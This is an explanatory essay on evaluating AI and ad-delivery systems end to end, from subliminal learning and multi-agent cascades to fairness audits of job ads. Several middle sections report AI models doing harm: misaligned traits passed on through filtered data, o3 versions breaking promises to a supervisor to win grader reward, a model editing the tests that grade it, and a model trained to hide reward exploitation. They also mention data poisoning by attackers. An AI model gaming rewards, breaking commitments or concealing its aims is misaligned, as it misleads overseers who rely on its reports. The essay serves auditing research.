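Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank controls how many weights LoRA adds. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

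Feng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They adjusted the training step size separately for each LoRA rank and found the effect strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the lowest-rank LoRA named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but only with far more data. Tang and colleagues observed this in a small model too. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it, and a seemingly technical choice can determine whether a trait passes on.

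A shared starting point is also less essential than it first seemed. Tang and colleagues trained small student models on number lists from a teacher model, then counted how many students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase among them of only 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from number lists, starting from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

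Having a favorite animal is a harmless trait, so Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment can be passed on in the same way. They trained teacher models to give bad responses on narrow topics, such as medical advice, and then had these models answer ordinary questions. Another AI model filtered out answers that still looked misaligned. The table shows how often Llama, a model from Meta, gave coherent but misaligned responses.

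| Model | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Llama before any of this training | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students trained on the teachers' filtered answers to general questions | 57.6% |
| Students trained on the teachers' answers to math problems | 25.6% |
| Students that wrote their own answers to general questions, with the teachers scoring them | 67.2% |

The last row is the most surprising, because those students were never trained on text from the teachers. They learned only from the probability the teacher assigned to each word they had written. In a similar experiment with another model, filtering out the student's misaligned answers before training on them did not reduce the effect. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment and not only on the content of the data.

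### What a data filter or a quick test can miss

A data filter audits one component, the training data. It can correctly show that a dataset never mentions owls or violence but miss the teacher model's influence, which remains in patterns that look meaningless. Facebook's rebuilt audience tool had a similar weakness, because removing users' sex from its inputs left other data that predicted it. But anyone with the right records could check whether a page's followers were mostly men. A link between owls and certain number patterns may exist only inside one model, so a person or a different model reading the data is unlikely to notice it.

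Testing the student directly is more promising, but the result can depend on the wording of the test. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as either Qwen or ChatGPT. They then asked each student about its preferences under different prompts. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned wolves, at the LoRA rank where each student showed the strongest effect.

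| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

Before training, the figure was 8.9%. An auditor who tested the second student only under the Qwen prompt would conclude that it mentioned wolves less often than an ordinary model, but under the ChatGPT prompt it mentioned them almost every time.

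According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data come from, as well as how models behave. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told the site that an attacker could publish useful training data that carried a hidden trait. He thought accidents were more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies.

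### Testing several versions from one training run

Even a thorough test of behavior may not reveal why a model behaves well. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's responses. If the grader rewards honesty, one model might be honest because its developers want honesty, and another because honesty earns a high score. The two will behave identically until the grader rewards something else.

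Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, measured how it changed across four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

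To find out what each version's behavior depended on, they fine-tuned copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. For another copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared the results:

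gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when leadership wants them

If the first copy used double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents always described two parties with conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users or developers shared it. The researchers also left the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might recognize the test and respond the way it thought the testers wanted.

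They repeated this for three coding habits and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

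The researchers then ran a similar test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
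| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An ordinary test of the late version would have found frequent promise-breaking, because the rate was already near 87% before the researchers added any documents. But it would not have shown how strongly the promise-breaking depended on what the grader rewarded.

Using the documents on only the late version would have revealed the 78-point gap but not its origin. The documents about the grader might have been more convincing than those about leadership, or the model might have favored the grader before this training began. The early version received the same documents and had a much smaller gap, so a difference in how convincing the documents were can't explain why the gap grew. If later versions had absorbed the documents better, the gaps between the other parties would probably have grown too. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several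 others and found none that accounted for the results.

A before-and-after comparison on another model supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded its work. For one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the retrained copy.

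The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main evaluations. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so if it found no gap in a new model, that result would be hard to interpret. An outside auditor could make the comparison only if the developer had saved earlier versions and was willing to share them.

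### How far the comparison with ad delivery goes

The ChatGPT update and the o3 results resemble ad delivery in two ways. First, the system optimized for a proxy. OpenAI wanted helpful responses and rewarded thumbs-up ratings, just as an ad platform predicts clicks, and neither company had to intend the side effect. Second, the optimization happened before the point where an auditor would normally test. Subliminal learning shares only the second feature, because the student model was imitating harmless data, not optimizing for a flawed measure of quality.

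No test of a hiring tool can detect the women who never saw the job ad. Training, however, leaves its effects in the model itself, so anyone with access to the finished model can look for them by questioning it as often as they like. A few questions about animals may expose a preference for owls that it picked up in training, and a test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem in the GPT-4o update.

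The tester still has to know what to look for. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward signal and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica so that other researchers could test auditing methods on it.

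Knowing how a model was trained can narrow the search for harms. An auditor who learns that the developer added a reward for thumbs-up ratings has a reason to test for flattery. An auditor who knows which model wrote the training data can test that model too, then check the model trained on that data for the same traits under the system prompt used in training.

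## Systems built from several AI models

A language model can pick up a fault during training, but a product can also fail when its model is sound, because companies combine models with other software before customers use them. A retailer's customer service chatbot, for example, might have these parts:

| Part | Job | Fault that a test of the model alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Finds company documents relevant to the question | It supplies last year's refund policy |
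| Language model | Writes an answer or chooses a tool | (the part under test) |
| Tools | Look up orders and issue refunds | They return another customer's order |
| Second model | Checks the draft answer | It approves a fluent answer based on the old policy |
| Filter | Sends risky answers to a person | It lets a polite but wrong answer through |
| Human reviewer | Decides what to do with those answers | The reviewer never receives the polite wrong answer |

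Companies often compare models by their scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Suppose the chatbot's model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right document, and none when it doesn't. If the retriever finds the right document 80% of the time, the chatbot answers only 76% of questions correctly (0.95 × 0.8).

How a company arranges the parts also matters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same throughout. They tested agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps, using tools and reacting to the results.

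More capable models scored higher on average under every arrangement. But compared with a single agent, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, while a team whose members worked separately scored 70.0% lower on a planning game. By the researchers' measure, teams working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. Benchmarking the model alone would give the same score in all these cases.

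### The cascade

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the word "cascade" for the way parts of an AI system affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. One part's effect can strengthen, weaken or cancel another's. They give the hypothetical example of a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
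2. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
3. Another company's software checks whether this is a mental health crisis and returns a yes.
4. The yes triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the server that runs the chatbot.
5. A language model receives the plan and the background, and writes a therapeutic response to a crisis.
6. The employee receives the response, and a passing moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report.

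The first clear error is the "yes" in step 3, and the later parts then work as intended. An auditor who gave the language model a crisis plan and graded its response would find nothing wrong. An auditor of the crisis detector might also miss the error if the test messages lacked the extra material from the database. Someone who tested the whole chatbot could discover that mild messages led to formal reports, but would still have to work out which part was responsible.

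The example also shows why a few trial conversations may not be enough. If the detector had returned a no in step 3, the message would have taken a different path, so trials in which the detector never returns a yes would not run the crisis plan.

Neumann and Singh distinguish this chain of components from a second chain, the people and organizations that control the components. As in hiring, each person or organization usually sees only its own part. If the vendor made the detector more sensitive, the employer could start receiving more crisis reports without changing anything itself.

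The argument is based on a short survey of existing audits and on invented examples. These explain how current tests could miss a cascade, but they are not evidence of how often cascades cause harm.

### Changing the order of four advisers

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of changing only how the models in a system are arranged. "Interaction topology" means which models receive which others' output, in what order, and how the system combines the results.

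The researchers created 5,760 loan applications, one for each combination of values of six attributes: a name suggesting the applicant's ethnicity, credit score, visa status, income, age and loan amount. Four copies of one model assessed each application, with instructions to act as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager respectively.

In the sequential arrangement, each copy received the application and all the earlier copies' answers, and the last copy made the decision. There are 24 possible orders for the four roles. In the parallel arrangement, the four copies answered separately and a judge, also a language model, made the decision.

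| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The table uses the full results from the paper's appendix. The main text gives smaller ranges, such as 14 points for the large models, and lists a fourth model for which the paper reports no results.

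Early judgments spread through the sequence. With the large models, the four copies agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later copies corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. With the small model, the copies agreed about 90% of the time, and later copies corrected 20% of errors.

The first copy's view seems to have carried through to the end. Agreement alone doesn't prove that later copies followed earlier ones, since four copies of one model might have agreed anyway, but then the order would hardly have mattered. It did matter for the larger Llama model, whose 21.7-point range means that at least about 1,250 of the 5,760 applications received different decisions in the strictest and most lenient orders.

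When an earlier copy described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers treated this as a warning, and denials were 23% higher than when the same data was described neutrally.

The parallel arrangement removed the effect of order, but with the small model the system approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores and all of those with medium or high scores. Bajaj and colleagues call this "functional collapse", because the system approves different groups at similar rates by no longer separating good risks from bad ones.

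This system would easily pass an audit based on the impact ratio. Each of the four visa categories covers 1,440 applications. Even if all of the roughly 98 rejected applicants had the same visa status, that group's approval rate would be 93% and its impact ratio 0.93. The lender would still learn almost nothing about who could repay.

### Whether the arrangement matters more than the model

In the paper's results, safety and fairness depend on model scale, despite the full title's claim that they do not depend on "Model Scale or Alignment". The effect of order was nearly two-thirds smaller in the large Llama model than in the small one, and only the small model approved almost everyone in the parallel arrangement. The large model approved about 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high scores. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the small model's near-universal approval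 to its limited capacity.

The experiments used the same role instructions for every model throughout and never compared better-aligned models with worse ones, so they can't show whether alignment matters. They do show that changing the arrangement can change thousands of decisions while the model stays the same, at least for three models from 2024 and invented loan applications.

Other experiments suggest that order has less effect when questions have a clear right answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) set up debates in which three models took turns answering multiple-choice questions over four rounds, then chose the final answer by majority vote. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The researchers tested ten such pairings on four benchmarks.

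| | Correct answers | Disagreements that ended with the stronger model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 41.3% | – |
| Stronger model alone | 62.3% | – |
| Team, stronger model last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Team, stronger model first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

Putting the stronger model first raised its influence by 21 points but the team's accuracy by only 2.3 points, although the stronger model was 21 points more accurate than the weaker one when each worked alone. The four advisers in Bajaj and colleagues' study had conflicting priorities, which may be why the first one affected the outcome so much.

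Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, also challenge the idea that more capable models defer more. They gave teams of models logic puzzles about who was lying. When most of a team started with a wrong answer, two of the stronger models in that majority corrected themselves 34% and 30% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a weak one. Wu and colleagues found no significant effect of order either. This is weaker evidence against Bajaj and colleagues, though, because Wu's team varied the order in which the models discussed the puzzle's characters, not which model went first.

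Using four copies of one model may also have made the loan system unusually prone to agreement. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that debates improve results more when the models' initial answers are more varied.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on fairness. The researchers built 20 teams of three different models, which discussed either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer would default. They then compared each team's results for men and women with those of its members working alone. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women for three of the teams that predicted income.

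| Team | Each member alone | Team, under two ways of exchanging answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 points | 13.3 and 13.6 points |
| 2 | 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 9.2 and 7.7 points |
| 3 | 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points | 8.0 and 9.9 points |

The first team had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. These examples are fragile, because the income test covered only 488 people and changing a handful of decisions could move a gap by two points.

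Across all the teams, the median change was a 3% smaller accuracy gap for income and an 8% smaller gap for credit, relative to a single member. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Mathematicians had already proved that a system built from fair parts can be unfair. In these experiments, combining models usually did little harm and sometimes helped, but testing the members separately would not have identified the teams that got much worse.

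### Failures in working systems

These experiments took place in laboratories. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 reports of failures in real systems, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to an on-call engineer.

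Two researchers separately recorded where each failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. They then sorted the failures into 23 types in five groups. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but they reached it only after two rounds of resolving differences.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
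| Retrieval | 38 | An out-of-date search index |
| Generation | 31 | A model that invents facts when its documents are poor |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool that holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration (deciding which part runs next) | 28 | Software that repeats a failed step forever |
| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | Text that changes when another program reads it |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The software that processed users' questions still used the old model. Similarity scores between questions and retrieved documents fell from an average of 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever kept returning the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.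 Either embedding model would have worked if it had been used for both the index and the questions.

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its automatic checks. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one part grew as it passed through others.

These percentages don't describe AI systems in general. The researchers selected only incidents with several interacting components, so the collection can't show how often such interactions cause failures. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or explained, so it probably undercounts silent failures. The open-source reports came mostly from users of two popular toolkits, and the company reports came from a small number of organizations. The categories are technical, so they don't show who the failures harmed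 or whether they harmed some groups more than others.

At least one reported cause looks wrong. Paul and Nandy write that an equality check failed because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between programs in two languages. But both languages normally store such numbers in a standard format in which these two values are identical.

The researchers then built a test system with six parts and deliberately caused each of the 23 types of failure, running 100 trials with and without each of several defenses. One defense, a "circuit breaker", cuts off a part that fails repeatedly and gives the other parts a prepared fallback response. It reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 parts to 0.4. Another defense, quality checks between parts, caught 73% of the silent failures. The checks could, for example, stop the retriever from passing on documents with low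 similarity scores. They added about an eighth of a second to each request.

When the system had at least three defenses, the average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this comparison favors the defenses, because the baseline had only basic monitoring and didn't retry failed steps after a delay, which is standard practice. They also tested the defenses against failures they had already classified, in a single system with older models. The results are good evidence that checks between parts can catch errors that checks within parts miss, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

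### Accidents without a broken part

Safety engineers had studied this problem in aircraft, factories and power stations long before companies began combining language models. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen even if no component has failed. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument in 1984, that parts working correctly can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition, known as systems safety, to AI. (The AUC in the title is a common measure of a model's accuracy.)

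Engineers test a component by checking that it meets its specification under assumed conditions. But the specification may not cover how other components, operators or managers will behave, and a component can meet it while pushing the whole system into a hazard, a state that can lead to harm. Safety therefore depends on how the components interact, and engineers can't establish it by combining the test results for each one.

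Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. A benchmark result can similarly mislead a company that uses an AI model in a different setting from the one tested.

Kroll and colleagues also discuss the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The operators insisted that they had followed safety procedures, and investigators found no single broken component. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to the reactor's control rods and kept poor records of them. But the paper says the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws, so "working as intended" here can only mean that the parts met their specifications, some of which were bad. A thorough review of the design might have found the danger without any new theory of accidents.

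In one example from AI, a healthcare model was meant to identify patients who needed extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost. The US healthcare system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how sick Black patients were. A test of how well it predicted costs would have missed this. The developers had worried about bias but didn't realize that training the model to predict costs would introduce it.

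Kroll and colleagues accept that testing components is necessary but argue that it isn't enough. They define a system so broadly, including data, software, staff, incentives and even political and economic forces, that the definition gives an auditor little help in deciding where to stop. Their evidence also consists mostly of disasters examined afterwards. Many organizations rush their work or discourage bad news without causing a catastrophe, so these disasters can't show how much each factor raises the risk.

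### What researchers usually measure

The tests that AI researchers propose still focus on components. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 papers that proposed ways to measure whether an AI system meets ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Of the 791 measures in those papers, 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, 25% how users interact with the output and 16% the data. (Some measures fall into more than one category.) Among the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output.

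The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. One measure, for example, counts how often a language model completes a sentence with something offensive. This can reveal a hazard, but it doesn't show whether anybody read the sentence or how it affected them. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and no paper discussed using its proposed measure for long-term monitoring.

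A measure can predict harm even if nobody has checked whether it does, so the review doesn't show that these measures are useless. Its main database search also only covered papers up to August 2023, before most work on systems that combine several language models. Few measures covered a whole system, and most of those concerned sustainability, such as total energy use, which researchers can add up across the parts.

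## What an end-to-end evaluation has to include

The researchers who tested job ads didn't know who got the jobs, and the auditors who tested hiring tools didn't know who had seen the ads. An evaluation that covers the whole route from ad to job has eight requirements:

1. Map the stages, with the owner and objective of each, so that no decision goes unexamined.
2. Fix the eligible population before the first stage, because an audit can't detect the exclusion of people it never counted.
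3. Choose a final outcome and count it in people, because a large number of views or clicks can come from a few people.
4. Measure each group at every handover, to locate the gap.
5. Change one stage at a time, to find out what causes the gap.
6. Test the stages together, because fair stages can form an unfair pipeline.
7. Check that closing the gap makes no group worse off.
8. Repeat the evaluation after updates, because each owner can change a stage without telling the others.

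### The map, the population and the outcome

The table of stages and owners in the earlier ad-to-hire example is a simple map, and a full one should include settings as well as algorithms. For example, Google gives nonprofits free advertising but limits their bids to $2 per click. Corpus and Koenecke point out in *Into the Unknown* that this seemingly neutral limit can keep the ads from women if women cost more to reach.

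A map could extend back indefinitely, to schools and families, so a practical starting point is the first decision that one of the organizations involved controls. The evaluator can then compare the people eligible at that point with the wider population to see who is already missing.

Suppose women make up 50% of a state's adults but 45% of the platform's eligible users, and 45% of the people who see an ad. The ad's audience has the same share of women as the eligible users, but relative to the state's population, women see the ad at 0.82 times men's rate. The platform's delivery didn't cause that shortfall, but an advertiser who wants to reach the whole state needs to know about it. Evaluators should choose the main baseline before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever looks better.

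Evaluators also have to decide which groups to compare. Meta's Variance Reduction System covers sex and race, but a state might care more about language. In California, ads for a food benefit consistently reached too few Spanish speakers, according to earlier research that Corpus and Koenecke cite.

An end-to-end evaluation should measure an outcome as close as possible to what people need, such as getting a job or a home. Georgia's campaign for a health insurance program spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads but missed its enrollment target. Ad views would have been a poor measure of whether people got insurance.

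Gaps in final outcomes are harder to detect, however, because those outcomes are rare. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are eligible, and an employer hires 30 men and 24 women. The impact ratio is 0.8, but chance could easily explain the gap. At the usual 5% threshold, a ratio of 0.8 becomes statistically significant only once the employer has hired about 170 men and 140 women. A small employer would need to combine several years of hiring data, or rely more on earlier stages, where the numbers are larger.

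### Dividing a gap among the stages

Suppose an evaluator counts men and women at each handover and finds the following.

| Point in the pipeline | Men | Women | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 100,000 | 100,000 | – | – | – |
| Saw the ad | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Applied | 5,000 | 2,700 | 10% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Hired | 500 | 297 | 10% | 11% | 1.1 |

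The overall ratio is 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.594, or about 0.59. It is hard to say how much each stage contributed, because the ratios multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln 0.594 = ln 0.6 + ln 0.9 + ln 1.1

−0.521 = −0.511 − 0.105 + 0.095

Dividing each term by the total gives each stage's share of the gap.

| Stage | Logarithm of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ad delivery | −0.511 | 98% |
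| Application | −0.105 | 20% |
| Hiring | +0.095 | −18% |
| Total | −0.521 | 100% |

Hiring has a negative share because it slightly favored women, which offset part of the gap. Evaluators should report the logarithms as well as the shares. If one stage had a ratio of 0.5 and another had 2.0, the logarithms would sum to zero and the shares would be undefined, even though both stages had large gaps.

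### Why a share of the gap is not a cause

The table seems to imply that fixing ad delivery would close nearly all of the gap. If the platform showed the ad to 50,000 women, the delivery ratio would be 1.0, and the overall ratio should rise to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

But this assumes that the additional 20,000 women would behave like the 30,000 who already saw the ad. The platform may not have shown them the ad because it correctly predicted that few would respond. Suppose only 4% of them apply, which adds 800 applicants to the original 2,700. Women's application rate is then 3,500 out of 50,000, or 7%, and the application ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.7, although nobody changed the application process. If the employer still hires 11% of female applicants, it hires 385 women and the overall ratio is 0.77, so the repair closes less than half of the gap.

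The result could also be better than the simple calculation predicts. If the platform underestimated the women it passed over, they might apply more often than the women it selected. The counts at each handover can't show which is the case, because they cover only the people who got through under the old system.

An experiment can measure how repairing the delivery system affects hiring. The platform could randomly assign half of the eligible people to the existing system and half to a repaired one, and the employer could treat applicants from both halves identically. Any difference in hiring beyond chance would then be an effect of the repair. Outsiders use paired ads instead, but these can't show what happened to people after they saw the ads.

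### Combinations, side effects and updates

Repairs can also interact. A clearer application form might have little effect while the platform shows the ad mainly to experienced applicants, but a large effect once the ad reaches newcomers. An evaluator who tested each repair separately would underestimate the benefit of making both.

Evaluators can test a subset of combinations when there are too many to test them all. A system with six parts and two versions of each has 64 combinations, but testing the current system and each single change takes only seven tests, and adding every pair of changes brings the total to 22. Evaluators can reduce this further by using the map to see which parts affect each other. These tests would miss a problem that needs three simultaneous changes, so evaluators also have to monitor outcomes in real use.

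To rule out levelling down, the evaluator has to report how many people in each group got the outcome before and after a repair, as well as the ratio. This is straightforward for ads, because a platform can show an ad to more women without showing it to fewer men. But if the employer in the example has exactly 797 vacancies, hiring more women means hiring fewer men. In that case, the evaluator can check that the employer didn't close the gap by leaving vacancies unfilled, and that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being hired.

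Updates require a new evaluation, but the first results after a change may be misleading. Corpus and Koenecke warn that a new ad campaign's results are unstable during its learning period. An evaluator should wait for the results to settle and then keep measuring. A yearly check like New York's could miss a harmful change for almost a year.

### A state agency's Google ads

Even an advertiser with a modest budget can meet some of these requirements. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised a website offering small-business owners advice and information about taxes and grants. Women own only 39% of American businesses, so the agency wanted the ads to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population.

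An outside marketing firm ran two campaigns on Google Search for 31 weeks in 2024, each with an average budget of $65 a day. The firm told Google to maximize clicks on the ad in one campaign and conversions in the other, where a conversion meant a further click on a useful part of the website. The campaigns were otherwise identical.

Google labels users as male, female or unknown. Users labeled unknown are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online activity, which is associated with low income. Among impressions shown to users labeled male or female, 55.0% in the clicks campaign went to men, compared with 48.6% in the conversions campaign, where the skew changed direction from week to week. Men were more likely than women to click on the ad in the clicks campaign, which might explain its skew, but the researchers couldn't isolate the cause.

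They then split the budget by gender, as Imana and colleagues had done in their test on Facebook. Targeting only men and women would have excluded unknown users. Google doesn't let advertisers target those users separately but does allow them to be combined with men or with women. The researchers therefore alternated between two arrangements:

- one campaign for women, and another for men and unknown users
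- one campaign for men, and another for women and unknown users

Each campaign in a pair got half the budget. The arrangements ran at different times so they wouldn't compete with each other, and the test lasted six weeks in early 2025. The table shows men's share of the impressions with a known gender.

| Campaign goal | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
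| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Targeting one gender at a time reduced the skew in the clicks campaign but pushed the conversions campaign too far toward men. Including unknown users barely changed the clicks campaign. The 99% confidence interval for its new figure, 53.3% to 56.1%, includes the original 55.0%, so the evidence that this version reduced the skew in impressions is weak. Corpus and Koenecke estimated that, over an audience as large as the original campaign's, including unknown users would have reached about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 for the single-gender version.

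The single-gender version cost the most per impression, and the original campaign cost the least. The version that included unknown users fell in between and narrowed the gap in cost between reaching men and women. In the single-gender clicks campaigns, 49.9% of the money but 52.2% of the impressions went to men, which implies that reaching women cost about 10% more per impression. At the same prices, the agency would have had to spend about 52% of the budget on women to reach both equally. The researchers recommend adjusting the budget split repeatedly as costs change.

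The original campaigns ran from April to November and the split campaigns in January and February, so changes in season or competition could explain some of the differences. The agency also counted impressions instead of people, and the study didn't follow users to see whether they started businesses. The study was therefore a partial evaluation, but it had a clear baseline and measured views, clicks and conversions separately.

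The agency's biggest obstacle was its marketing contractor, which held the data, kept no documentation and shared figures only when asked. The agency has since written a specification for the data it will require from future contractors. Any organization that buys advertising or hiring software could do the same at little cost when it signs a contract.

### Unknown and inferred race or gender

As in New York's hiring audits, missing information makes the results less certain. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several gender splits for users whose gender was unknown. Their estimates changed little if those users were evenly split or resembled the known ones, but the skew toward men increased if 58% were men, one marketing company's estimate for Google's users as a whole.

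Evaluators can instead infer the missing information, but their guesses may be wrong. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied Meta's method for estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes. They applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, using Meta's 50% probability threshold. Of the people the method labeled Black, 47% were white.

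These errors tend to hide skew. Suppose a researcher runs two ads to an audience of 5,000 people labeled Black and 5,000 labeled white. The platform shows the first ad to 8% of Black users and 12% of white users, and the second to 10% of both. If the labels are correct, the first ad reaches 400 Black and 600 white users. If half of the people labeled Black are actually white and 15% of those labeled white are actually Black, it reaches 10% of the "Black" list and 11.4% of the "white" list.

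| | Correct labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| First ad, viewers labeled Black / white | 400 / 600 | 500 / 570 |
| Second ad, viewers labeled Black / white | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Gap between the ads in the share labeled Black | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| Z | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A Z of 1.5 is below the one-sided test's threshold of 1.645, so the researcher would miss a large skew. Imana and colleagues proved that inference errors always shrink the measured gap if the platform's skew follows people's true race. If there is no skew, the errors affect both ads equally and don't create one.

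The researchers also developed a correction. They measure the error rates on a dataset that includes people's race, then use those rates to estimate from the ad's totals how many Black and white users actually saw it. In simulations, the correction revealed skews that the uncorrected test missed, especially with small audiences. However, it can enlarge a random gap as well as a real one, and it doesn't account for uncertainty in the error rates, so a significant result after correction is less certain than it appears.

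Requiring a higher probability before assigning a label reduces the errors. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% cut the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47% to 38%. But a higher threshold also excludes people whose names and addresses say little about their race. Buying labels from data brokers may be no better, since earlier tests found some brokers' labels less accurate than a coin toss.

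Inference errors might also make the racial gaps that Meta reports too small, but Imana and colleagues did not test this.

### Who can see which data

No party to a job ad can see the whole pipeline.

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Ad platform | Eligible users, bids, predictions and who saw the ad | Who got the job |
| Employer | Its own targeting and budget, applicants and hires | Which eligible users didn't see the ad |
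| Vendor of hiring software | Applications and scores | Who saw the ad |
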